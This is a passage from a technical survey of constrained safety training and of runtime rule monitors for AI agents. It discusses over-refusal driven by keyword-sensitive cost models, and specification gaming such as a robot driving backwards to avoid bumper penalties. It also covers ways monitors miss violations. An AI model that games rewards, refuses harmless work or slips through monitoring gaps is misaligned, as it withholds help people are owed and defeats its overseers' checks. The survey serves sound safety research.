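Human judges also compared the models' answers, and Dai and colleagues converted the judges' choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. The final model scored 238 points higher than Alpaca-7B on harmlessness and 364 points higher on helpfulness. Under the standard Elo formula, a 364-point lead means judges would prefer the final model's answer for helpfulness about 89% of the time.

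Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. In GPT-4 evaluations, none matched Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Using a safety classifier's output as the cost improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did, which suggests that the comparisons added information missing from the labels.

These results are for a weak model from 2023, so the gain in helpfulness doesn't show how the method would affect a more capable one. The cost model was also imperfect. A version trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified 86% of test answers as safe or unsafe and agreed with annotators on 70% of comparisons.

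### When safe answers pay for a harmful one

Suppose a model answers ten prompts. Nine answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of +8. The average is (−9 + 8)/10 = −0.1, which is below a limit of zero even though one answer is almost certainly harmful. Ten borderline answers with a cost of +0.1 each would exceed the limit.

A limit of −3 would catch the first case, but not nine answers at −5 and one at +8, which average −3.7. Because safe answers have negative costs, a budget of zero no longer rules out every violation.

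Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this effect "safety compensation". Their method, RePO, replaces the cost C with max(C, 0), so a very safe answer can no longer offset a harmful one. In the example with nine answers at −1, the average new cost is 0.8. It would be zero only if every answer were safe.

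Each training step works as follows:

1. Sample a batch of prompts and generate an answer to each.
2. Split the answers by whether their cost is above zero.
3. For safe answers, train on the reward alone.
4. For unsafe answers, train on the reward minus λ times the cost, rescaled by 1/(1 + λ).
5. Raise λ in proportion to the average of max(C, 0), up to a fixed maximum.

Because the budget is zero and costs are non-negative, λ can only rise. Peng and colleagues prove that their formulation is equivalent to requiring every answer to be safe, but the proof allows λ to grow without limit. In practice they cap λ, so a large enough reward could still outweigh the penalty for a harmful answer.

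The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF on two base models. It also includes SACPO, which trains for safety and helpfulness one after the other, without a separate reinforcement-learning stage.

| Base model | Method | Average cost | Answers with cost ≤ 0 | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
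| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | none | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

With Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF's average cost was far below zero, but more than 9% of its answers had a positive cost. RePO reduced that share to about 4% and also had a higher average reward.

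GPT-4's verdicts are better evidence than the middle columns, which come from the same cost model that trained RePO. The verdicts support the ranking, but they put RePO's rate of unsafe answers much higher, at 28%. Part of the difference arises because GPT-4 judged answers to mostly different prompts.

### Limits on the worst answers

Constraints on average cost remain common despite this weakness. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes the expected-cost constraint as a relaxation that many researchers use to make training feasible. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this constraint with a cost model that the Safe RLHF team released.

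In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) defend constraining the average cost, arguing that a constraint on every answer would make training brittle because it would depend on the single worst violation. Their method, CS-RLHF, subtracts λ · max(E[C] − d, 0) from the reward, where E[C] is the average cost, d is its limit and λ is fixed. Because the maximum is taken after averaging, safe answers can still offset harmful ones. Costs lie between 0 and 1, which restricts this effect, but with a limit of 0.1, nine answers at 0 and one at 1 would pass. The proof that the average stays close to its limit requires a sufficiently large λ, although in practice they choose a moderate value by experiment.

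HC-RLHF, a 2025 method, requires high confidence that the expected cost is within its limit. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, instead compare the whole distribution of costs with that of the model before safety training. They sort the costs of each model's answers and compare the two lists from lowest to highest:

∫ w(q) · max(Q_old(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ, with q running from 0 to 1

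Q(q) is the cost that a share q of answers does not exceed, w(q) weights each part of the cost distribution, and κ is the required improvement, which the paper sets to 10. Putting all the weight on the highest-cost answers gives a version based on CVaR.

With equal weights, a model can pass even when its highest cost rises sharply. Suppose nine of ten sorted costs fall by 12 and the highest rises by 50. The improvements contribute 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 and the deterioration contributes nothing, so the model passes. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the condition guarantees lower risk only if no part of the distribution gets worse, and say that such deteriorations typically shrink towards zero as training converges. The CVaR version avoids this failure because it gives the nine improvements no weight.

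In tests on the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B with three seeds, the cost model classified 97% of the CVaR version's answers as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 92% for the version with equal weights. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF even though it gave fewer unsafe answers. It was also less helpful according to the reward model.

They also tested on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The CVaR version's answer was less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%, with the rest tied. That lead is smaller than the variation between seeds. A version with exponentially rising weights had a larger lead, at 28.0% to 19.9%.

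These distributions pool the answers to all prompts, so a few difficult prompts could account for the whole tail. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier approach that takes the worst answers to each prompt separately, but that approach applies CVaR to the reward and does not use a learned cost.

All these methods retrain the model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves it unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost when the model generates text.

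### Refusals and sensitive words

Dai and colleagues recognise that a model can satisfy any of these constraints by refusing to answer. They reply that the separate reward penalises unhelpful refusals and that the multiplier falls once the model is within its limit. They cite the gain in helpfulness as evidence that the balance works. Peng and colleagues found the opposite on their own test prompts, where Safe RLHF's average reward was 0.71 below that of Alpaca-7B and 1.20 below that of Llama3.2-3B. The two evaluations used different judges and prompts, so they don't settle how much the method reduces helpfulness.

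Constraining the average cost may itself encourage excessive caution. Lowering the cost of an already safe answer from −1 to −10 lowers the average, which allows other answers to be more harmful. So while the multiplier is positive, training rewards the model for making harmless answers even safer. RePO removes this incentive because the rectified cost is zero in both cases.

The cost model can also mark harmless answers as unsafe because they contain sensitive words. Pandit and colleagues give the example of a novelist who asks how a character could realistically pick a lock. Safe RLHF's cost model marked the answer as unsafe, even though it recommends calling a locksmith. The model also marked as unsafe a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical".

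A larger test covered Safe RLHF's answers to 1,000 prompts. Its cost model marked only 94 as safe, and human experts agreed on 86 of them. The experts judged at least 714 of the 1,000 answers safe, so the cost model flagged at least 628 answers they considered safe.

This result is hard to reconcile with the 86% accuracy that Dai and colleagues measured, or with the 90.6% of Safe RLHF answers that had a cost of at most zero in Peng and colleagues' test. Pandit and colleagues chose many prompts with sensitive terms or disguised harmful requests, which may explain part of the difference. They also tested a rival to their own cost model on data from the corpus they had built.

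They attribute some of the errors to the loss. They argue that k answers to a prompt produce k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels, so the comparisons can push a safe answer's cost above zero just because the other answers are safer. But the loss that Dai and colleagues print has two label terms for every comparison, so the label terms grow as fast as the comparisons. If two safe answers both have a cost of zero, the comparison pushes the more harmful one's cost up with a strength of 0.5, and its label pushes it down equally hard. If the other answer's cost is lower, the label's push is stronger. The cost model may still react to keywords, but this argument doesn't explain why.

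A policy trained with a bad cost model also doesn't necessarily refuse too much. Pandit and colleagues used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. The Safe RLHF policy's answers scored 0.07 out of 1 when Safe RLHF's cost model judged them and 0.89 when people did, with people counting 221 correct non-refusals and 179 correct refusals. CS-RLHF's answers did only slightly better, with 225 and 191. The Safe RLHF policy therefore seems to have answered most harmless prompts despite its cost model's errors.

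CS-RLHF trains its cost model on safe-or-unsafe labels, without comparisons. Human judges preferred its policy to Safe RLHF in 59% of comparisons for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, counting each tie as half a win. But its labelling rule marks any information with a possible malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user intends. Even a cost model that matched these labels perfectly would therefore count realistic lock-picking advice for the novelist as a violation.

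### Harms outside the categories

The 14 categories determine what the learned cost can cover. One of them, "Controversial Topics, Politics", includes discussion of divisive subjects. An annotator who applies it literally might mark a balanced account of an election debate as unsafe, and a model trained on such labels would learn to avoid the topic.

Other harms have no obvious category, such as code with a security flaw or flattery that encourages a bad investment. Annotators might stretch a category to include them, but they aren't instructed to.

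Safe RLHF also handles only single exchanges. A user could split a dangerous request into several harmless-looking questions, each with an answer that is safe by itself. Dai and colleagues propose extending the method to longer conversations and more kinds of preference, and they recommend additional checks before and after the model answers.

The published tests provide little evidence about harms outside the 14 categories. Dai and colleagues wrote part of their test set around those categories, so the final figure of 2.45% mainly describes harms that the annotators already knew to look for. HarmBench contains new prompts, but a new request for weapon instructions, for example, still falls into one of the 14 categories.

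Pandit and colleagues tested Safe RLHF and their own method, CS-RLHF, on 120 prompts that disguised a harmful request, for example as role-play. Their cost model classified only 22 of Safe RLHF's answers as safe, compared with 106 of CS-RLHF's. Using their own cost model favours CS-RLHF, but a gap this large suggests that Safe RLHF's policy had not learned to recognise familiar harms in unfamiliar wording.

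### A label for the whole trajectory

An annotator who marks a 300-word answer unsafe doesn't identify which sentence made it unsafe. Safe RLHF assigns the whole cost to the last token, much as SafeVLA assigns the cost of a violation to its last step, so the learning algorithm has to determine which earlier words were responsible.

Robots raise the same problem when people judge recordings of their behaviour. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, study what a learner can do without a cost for each step. They train a network V that gives every state a safety value, using only comparisons of short clips:

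loss = −log σ( Σ V(states in the safer clip) − Σ V(states in the other clip) )

The loss depends only on the sum of the state values in each clip. If a robot always brakes late and then enters a hazard in the same clip, values of −1 and −9 for the two states fit the comparisons as well as −9 and −1. The comparisons can therefore show that the clip was dangerous, but not which state made it dangerous.

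Haroon and Fleming avoid relying on single steps by selecting whole trajectories:

1. Score each recorded trajectory by the average value of its states.
2. Draw 200 recordings at random and ask whether each exceeded its cost budget.
3. Starting with the safest-scoring 15%, test whether the selection contains too many unsafe trajectories, and enlarge it for as long as the test succeeds.
4. Train a policy to imitate the selected recordings.

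In the main experiments, the method has at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection that is more than 25% unsafe. At the first threshold, the selection includes about 30 of the 200 labelled recordings, and the test succeeds if at most four of them are unsafe. If the test fails, the method issues no certificate and uses a cautious selection instead.

The resulting policies stayed within budget on average in 12 of 15 tasks, as many as when Haroon and Fleming used a label for every recording. The method certified its selection in only four tasks. Some of the safe policies did very little, with returns of −0.10 on PointButton1 and −0.91 on CarButton2.

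The certificate applies to the recordings, not to the policy that imitates them. In the Swimmer task, 14.5% of the selected recordings were unsafe, within the 25% limit, but the policy's average cost was 59, which exceeded the budget of 20.

Knowing exactly which step was at fault might not have helped. Haroon and Fleming also tried giving safer steps more weight during imitation, using exact costs instead of learned ones. Costs still reached 235 for HalfCheetah and 169 for Ant, against a budget of 20. They explain that avoiding a hazard takes several coordinated steps, which this weighting breaks up.

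In these experiments the benchmark's own cost function, not people, supplied both the comparisons and the 200 labels, so they contain none of the disagreements found among Safe RLHF's annotators. Haroon and Fleming simulated labelling errors, which made the selection less accurate but never led to a false certificate. The labels also have the same omissions as the benchmark, such as the vase in PointGoal1 that carries no cost.

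### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

Designers can also try to infer a constraint from how a skilled person acts. Suppose an operator always steers the delivery robot through the dry corridor, which returns 4, although the shortcut would return 10. If the operator is trying to maximize the return, giving up 6 on every delivery suggests that something about the shortcut is forbidden.

The operator may be avoiding wet tiles, a narrow doorway or the patients' beds nearby. The demonstrations don't reveal which, because all three rules lead to the same route. The rules would lead to different routes in another building where the shortcut is dry. Recordings from varied buildings would help, but only if the possible reasons don't always occur together.

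The inference also depends on knowing the reward. If the operator prefers the dry corridor because it is quieter, a learner that doesn't know this may mistake the preference for a safety rule. The operator also reveals a constraint only by giving up reward to obey it. If a gas canister is in a room that no delivery passes through, the recordings can't show that the operator avoids it, because the operator would have stayed out of that room anyway.

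Recordings of bad behaviour can supply some of the missing information. OSIL, a 2026 method by Haroon and Fleming, learns a cost for each step from a set of less preferred trajectories and penalises that cost during imitation. Someone must still identify the bad trajectories, and the method cannot learn about a hazard that appears in neither those trajectories nor the demonstrations it imitates.

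## Rules about the order of actions: language-model agents that call tools

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, such as programs that look up an order, issue a refund or delete a file. Each call has a name and arguments in a fixed format, so a program can test it exactly, without the learned judgment that Safe RLHF needs for free text. Many safety rules for these agents concern order, such as never issuing a refund before checking the customer's identity.

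### The same calls in a different order

Suppose a shop's agent makes three calls in a session:

| Call | Session A | Session B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | find customer by email | look up order 17 |
| 2 | look up order 17 | refund order 17 |
| 3 | refund order 17 | find customer by email |

Session A follows the rule and session B breaks it, but both contain the same three calls with the same arguments. A test that checks each call separately gives the same results in both sessions, so it has to allow both or reject both.

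A monitor with memory can distinguish a refund issued before the customer is verified from one issued after. Its state starts as "unverified" and changes to "verified" when the customer lookup succeeds, and it rejects any refund while the state is "unverified". This is the same kind of automaton used for the carpet rule. If the agent can access several customers' records, the monitor must also store which customer was verified and check that the order belongs to that customer. With only one bit of memory, verifying one customer would permit a refund on another's order.

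In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) built four traces in which every call is legitimate by itself but the sequence breaks a rule. The violations are a refund before a policy check, a change to a file after a money-laundering check, a third transfer when the limit is two, and a message sent without reconfirmation after the agent has read untrusted content. Their monitor catches all four, and checking each call separately catches none. They built the traces to show this difference, so the result doesn't show how common such violations are.

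### The rule language of Agent-C

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, a program that checks a language model's tool calls before the tools run. The developer writes rules about the trace, which is the list of calls so far with their arguments and results. The language has five main predicates, where P and Q stand for tools:

| Predicate | Meaning | Example |
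|---|---|---|
| Forall | every call to P meets a condition | never delete the folder /root |
| Exists | some call to P meets a condition | create resource 456 at some point |
| Before | every call to P has an earlier matching call to Q | open a file before reading it |
| After | every call to P has a later matching call to Q | close a file after opening it |
| Seq | a call to P occurs, and later a matching call to Q | use resource 123, then dispose of it |

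An agent that never calls P satisfies Before automatically, whereas Seq requires both calls to happen.

For the shop, a Before rule requires the agent to look up a customer by email before it opens an order. The lookup must have found a customer, the order must exist, and that customer must own it. The trace may not show who owns the order, so Agent-C looks this up in the shop's database through read-only functions that the tool developers supply. Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the data in the meantime.

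The written policy lets customers identify themselves by email or by name and postcode, but Kamath and colleagues' example rule accepts only an email lookup. Used alone, the rule would block some customers whom the policy allows.

### Checking a call before the tool runs

Agent-C checks each call as follows:

1. The model generates a tool name and arguments, and Agent-C checks that the arguments have the right types.
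2. Agent-C looks up any facts about the database that the rules mention.
3. It adds the proposed call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into a logical formula.
4. A solver, which is a program that searches for values that make a formula true, looks for a continuation of the trace that satisfies every rule.
5. If the solver finds one, the tool runs. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the call and the model generates another.

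With an open-weight model, Agent-C can return to the point where the tool name began and generate from there. Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to resend the whole prompt. Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on the small open model Qwen3-8B. On retail tasks, returning to the tool name discarded about 18 tokens per use of the model and led to 42% task success, while resending the prompt discarded about 257 and led to 37%.

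If the model produces no permitted call within a fixed number of attempts, Agent-C instead calls a tool named emit_error, which only records a message with the possible reasons. The model receives this message at its next step.

The solver looks for just one continuation that satisfies the rule because of rules like After. An agent that has just opened a file hasn't closed it yet but still can. If Agent-C required every possible continuation to satisfy the rule, the agent could never open a file. The test is similar to checking membership of the feasible set, except that the continuation only has to be logically possible, so Agent-C will let the agent open a file even if the tool for closing files is broken.

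### What the theorem covers

The main theorem is that a compliant trace stays compliant when Agent-C adds a call to it, however the model behaves. This holds because Agent-C issues a call from the model only when the solver has found a compliant continuation, and no rule mentions emit_error. If the solver runs out of time, Agent-C discards the call, so a timeout can make the agent fail its task but can't cause a violation.

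"Compliant" here means that the agent can still satisfy all the rules. A compliant agent has therefore broken no prohibition so far, since no later call can undo a violation such as issuing a refund too early. But it may never take an action that the rules still require.

Agent-C therefore also checks the trace when the model answers the customer instead of calling a tool. If the trace can end there without breaking a rule, the run ends safely, and a second theorem guarantees that every run that ends safely satisfies all the rules. If an obligation is still open, the run ends with an error, and the second theorem doesn't apply. Although Agent-C can block a call, it can't make the model generate a missing one.

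The rule language also excludes conditions on the result of a call that hasn't run yet. For example, if a rule required a refund to succeed, the refund could still fail after Agent-C had approved it.

### Compliance and task success

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, where a language model plays customers of a retailer (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). A task counts as a success only if the agent completes it and follows the policy. They compared Agent-C with AgentSpec, which is also a rule-based monitor, and with DynaGuard, a language model that checks whether the agent follows the written policy.

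| Model | Guard | Retail: compliant | Retail: success | Airline: compliant | Airline: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | none | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
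| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | none | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |

The theorem predicts full compliance, so that result mainly confirms that the program works. The success rates are more informative, because blocking calls could easily have lowered them. They rose for every model, though the gain for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the airline tasks was less than one task in 50. Part of the rise occurs because an unguarded run that completes the task but breaks a rule counts as a failure. Making such runs compliant raises the success rate even if the agent completes no more tasks.

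For each domain, Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. They judged harm by a hand-written list of forbidden calls for each task. Unguarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 did harm in 5 of the 17 retail tasks (29%), and no model did any with Agent-C. The sample is small. The same researchers also wrote the tasks and encoded the rules, so the tasks probably include few harms that the rules don't cover.

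The checks also take time. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average with Agent-C and 333 seconds without a guard.

### Contracts that compile to automata

Xiao and colleagues write their rules in temporal logic and compile them to automata. Their system, ContrAgent, updates each rule's memory after every call instead of giving a solver the whole trace, so the work per call doesn't grow with the length of the session.

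Each rule is a contract with two parts, an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent. For example, the assumption may be that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and the guarantee may be that the agent refunds no more than the authorised amount. When something goes wrong, the monitor can report whether the environment or the agent failed. ContrAgent also checks in advance whether the contracts contradict one another, because a monitor with contradictory rules might block every call.

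The main test used SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven domains, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. Success is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks that were refused or blocked.

| Condition | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
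| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, safety fell to 45% when the rules were only in the prompt but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. Success with ContrAgent fell to 68%, because a monitor doesn't make the model better at its task.

The contracts did less well on recorded runs. Xiao and colleagues applied them to 5,435 unsafe runs from 23 models and detected about 75%. Correcting the most influential input to the contracts raised the detection rate by only 0.3 percentage points, so they attribute the remaining misses to violations that no contract covers. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the contracts detected only 55% of 95 unsafe runs, which is hard to reconcile with the same model's 98% safety in the live test.

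On another benchmark, τ²-bench, they counted how often an agent completed a task in all four attempts without breaking any rule. Claude 3.7 never did, although it completed between 25% and 60% of the tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain. Almost all its successful runs broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, its scores in the three domains were 59%, 26% and 19%. As with SafeVLA's binary costs, one frequent and probably minor violation had hidden how well the agent did otherwise.

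### Verifying the plan before the first call

A monitor may block a call too late to save the task. Suppose a travel-booking agent books a non-refundable hotel and then tries to make the flight change the customer needed, which the airline's policy forbids. The monitor correctly blocks the change, but the customer has already paid for the hotel.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the model write a plan first, with conditions and branches. A verifier then tries to prove that each call meets its tool's requirements, that the plan has no dead ends, and that every path through it obeys the rules. In one example, the plan looks up a booking and cancels it if it is less than 24 hours old. The verifier rejects this plan because the policy also requires a check that the passenger hasn't already flown part of the trip. The model gets up to eight retries to repair a plan.

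A monitor still checks every call, because the model may not follow its plan or the verifier may not finish the proof. After the monitor blocks a call, the plan shows the model which steps remain.

He et al. tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks. No run with Soteria broke a rule, while the other methods reached at most 93% compliance. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models. Toolathlon consists of long tasks with files, documents and a terminal.

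| Tasks | Completed, no guard | Completed without a violation, no guard | Completed with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

On Toolathlon, Soteria increased the number of tasks completed without a violation but reduced the total number completed. Whether this is an improvement depends on the rules. For example, one rule requires the agent to read each file back after writing it, but a run that skips this step may still produce a good file.

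Verified plans alone did not prevent violations. Without the monitor, GPT-5.4-mini broke rules 12 times on the 50 airline tasks. In the full system, 65 of its 68 plans passed verification, so most of these violations probably came from the model departing from a correct plan. Adding the monitor eliminated the violations and raised the success rate from 50% to 60%. The comparison doesn't test the monitor without a plan, so it doesn't show how much of the final success rate is due to planning.

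Planning raised the cost per airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 from $0.32 without a guard to $0.80. On Toolathlon, it lowered the cost from $0.97 to $0.43 because the agent needs only one plan per task and wastes fewer steps. The main experiments with Agent-C, ContrAgent and Soteria use different models and tasks, so these numbers can't be used to rank the three systems.

### Where the rules come from

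All three systems need someone to turn a policy document into formal rules. Dantas and colleagues identify this step as the main bottleneck in their survey of 38 studies. On one benchmark for translating descriptions of planning problems into a formal language, 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations had valid syntax, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best model trained for the task got the meaning right in 34.2% of cases. A monitor that enforces a mistranslated rule can report full compliance while the agent breaks the real policy.

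Newer models and simpler rules may give better results. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote Agent-C's retail rules from the policy text, Qwen3-8B achieved the same compliance and success as with hand-written rules. This result comes from a single domain with a clearly written policy.

For Soteria, a language model drafted the rules and the researchers checked them clause by clause. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced 24, 33 and 41 rules. The researchers also corrected mistaken rules and added missing ones while they audited the results. This is sensible, but the reported 100% compliance therefore refers to rules revised after they had seen results. A company's first version of rules for a new domain will probably be less complete.

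### Blocking a call or changing the policy

The survey covers several ways to enforce a rule. Agent-C and AgentSpec block calls at run time. ProbGuard learns a statistical model of the agent's behaviour and intervenes when a violation becomes likely. This reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% in a study of household agents. Other methods train the model to avoid unsafe actions, for example with rewards in a sandbox.

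Blocking a call leaves the model's weights unchanged. The error message may change what the model does in the rest of the session, but in the next session the model is as likely as before to propose the forbidden call. If the monitor is removed, the violations return, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 breaks the rules in 30% of airline tasks.

Training with a cost teaches the agent to propose fewer forbidden calls, even without a monitor, but it doesn't guarantee that any single run will follow the rules. Suppose a designer assigns a cost of 1 to each run that breaks the retail policy and sets a budget of 0.1 for the average cost per run. Unguarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke that policy in 7% of runs, so it would meet the budget without further training. At that rate, about 700 of 10,000 customers would have a run that breaks the policy, while a monitor with correct rules would prevent all of these violations.

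A monitor also has to evaluate its predicate before the action happens. This is easy for tool calls, but SafeVLA's push test for unstable objects works only in a simulator, so it can be a training cost but not a run-time filter.

The two approaches can share a rule. Xiao and colleagues plan to compile their contracts into reward machines, which are automata that assign rewards during training. A model trained this way might attempt fewer violations, and the monitor would block those that remained.

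Frequent blocking can keep an agent from completing its tasks. In one τ-bench study that Dantas and colleagues review, a guard stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agent completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. They attribute Agent-C's better results to the way it searches for a permitted alternative after each rejected call. They rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the field's nine main claims, so these results may not hold for other kinds of agents.

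### Harm from permitted calls

The theorems guarantee that a trace satisfies the rules, not that the outcome is good. Suppose a customer has bought two cameras and wants to return the broken one. The agent identifies the customer, looks up the purchase, records the customer's approval and returns the working camera for a refund to the original card. Every call is permitted, and the calls are in the correct order. The rules can't prevent this mistake because the database shows who owns the cameras but not which one is broken.

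Even the approval in this example is only the model's report. For the τ-bench tests, Kamath and colleagues added a tool that the model calls to record the customer's approval in the trace. Agent-C checks for this call but doesn't interpret the conversation, so if the model mistakes "I'd rather think about it" for a yes and calls the tool, the confirmation rule is satisfied without the customer's approval.

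Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that ContrAgent can enforce only rules that can be checked from the structure of the tool calls, and that harmful free text needs a separate check. Their τ²-bench library contains the 37 policy rules that depend on tool names, arguments and call order, and leaves out those that need facts from the environment's database. Soteria's proofs assume that each tool behaves as described. If a result contradicts the description, Soteria stops the run, but by then the tool has already acted.

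A monitor can also miss changes in the environment between observations. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* that an evaluator that checks only text logs and the final state can miss a violation that later steps erase. Their evaluator therefore records the relevant parts of the environment throughout the run.

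Sometimes an action does harm only when it is repeated. If the rules allow an agent to send a customer a reminder and don't limit the number, the monitor will allow the fortieth reminder as well as the first. A designer who thinks of this can add a limit, like ContrAgent's limit of two transfers.

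## Harms that no cost term names: side effects

A side effect is a harmful change the agent causes that neither its reward nor its cost accounts for. Tightening the budget or raising the penalty weight doesn't help, because both affect the agent only through the cost.

### A cost of zero under any multiplier

Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, train teams of agents inside a learned simulator that predicts reward and cost, so the agents need fewer runs in the real environment. They also describe a case that this training can't fix. An agent with a cost budget of zero chooses once between a safe action, with reward 0 and cost 0, and an unsafe action, with reward 1 and cost 1. The simulator predicts both rewards correctly, but its data contained no example of the harm, so it predicts zero cost for both actions.

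The policy chooses the action with the higher reward minus λ times cost, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier:

| λ | Safe action | Unsafe action, correct cost | Unsafe action, predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | −99 | 1 |

The agent prefers the safe action once λ exceeds 1 if the predicted cost is correct. But if the predicted cost is zero, the unsafe action scores 1 higher at every λ. Real runs keep incurring a cost of 1, so λ grows without limit while the policy stays the same.

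A cost that is merely too low is easier to correct. If the simulator predicted 0.5 for the unsafe action, any λ above 2 would be enough. Shmueli and Shperberg found that their simulator underestimated the real cost in 17 of 18 runs, typically by about a third. This is one reason they adjust λ using measured rather than predicted costs.

In their example, the rising multiplier at least signals a problem, because the real environment still records the cost. If the designer had left the hazard out of the cost function, the measured cost would also be zero, the multiplier would not rise, and the training record would show perfect compliance.

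### Three ways to miss a hazard

The designer may not think of a hazard. Suppose the delivery robot's cost covers wet tiles and collisions, and the robot drives over a power cable and pulls it out of its socket. The cost doesn't change, because no term covers the cable. Asking a language model for missing rules, as SafeVLA did with GPT-4, can help only if the training environment can represent the hazard.

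The designer may also name the right hazard but measure it with a sensor that can miss it. In the best-known example, the owner of a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner reportedly connected it to a neural network, rewarded speed and penalised hits on the bumper sensors. The robot learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers at the back.

This story is plausible, but the evidence for it is only anecdotal. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a widely copied list of such cases, traces it to one tweet by a user called Custard Smingleigh, which the compilers found through a Tumblr blog. The entry has no paper, code or video. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that introduced the list, says that the list combines older ones and invites readers to submit more cases, so inclusion doesn't mean that anyone reproduced the result.

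The same list has a similar case with a published source, a 2004 paper by Peter Vamplew. A Lego robot rewarded for staying on a track learned to reverse along a straight section, by alternating left and right turns, instead of following the track round a bend.

With a faulty sensor, a heavier penalty can increase the harm. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner gets a reward of 10 for driving forwards and 9 for driving backwards. Driving forwards causes three collisions, all of which its bumpers register, while driving backwards causes five that the bumpers miss. With a penalty of w for each registered collision, driving forwards scores 10 − 3w and driving backwards scores 9. Once w exceeds a third, the robot drives backwards, and actual collisions rise from three to five.

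Finally, the cost may include the hazard but carry too little weight in training. Shmueli and Shperberg tested several values of the cost weight λ in a StarCraft battle between two teams of eight marines. The cost counts lost units, plus survivors if the battle ends with enemies still alive. They rescaled reward and cost to have equal weight at λ = 1.

| λ | Average cost | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
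| fixed at 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| adjusted during training, 0.54 at the end | 2.05 | 95% |
| fixed at 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| fixed at 5 | 8.00 | 0% |

No setting met the budget of zero. At λ = 5 the agents avoided combat, so they won no battles and the cost counted all eight marines. Each setting had three runs, so the small difference between 0.54 and 1 may be chance. This is the only one of the three problems that changing λ can reduce.

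### A box in the corner

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test environments for problems like these. In a gridworld, the agent moves one cell at a time on a board of square cells. Each environment has a visible reward, which the agent learns from, and a hidden performance score, which measures what the designers wanted.

In the side-effects task, the agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step. A box blocks the direct path. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it will stay for good, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the right, where the agent can still push it back. The hidden score equals the reward minus 10 if the box ends in a corner, or minus 5 if it ends against a continuous wall. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the task, gives the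 totals for both routes:

| Push | Steps | Reward | Hidden penalty | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down, into the corner | 5 | 45 | 10 | 35 |
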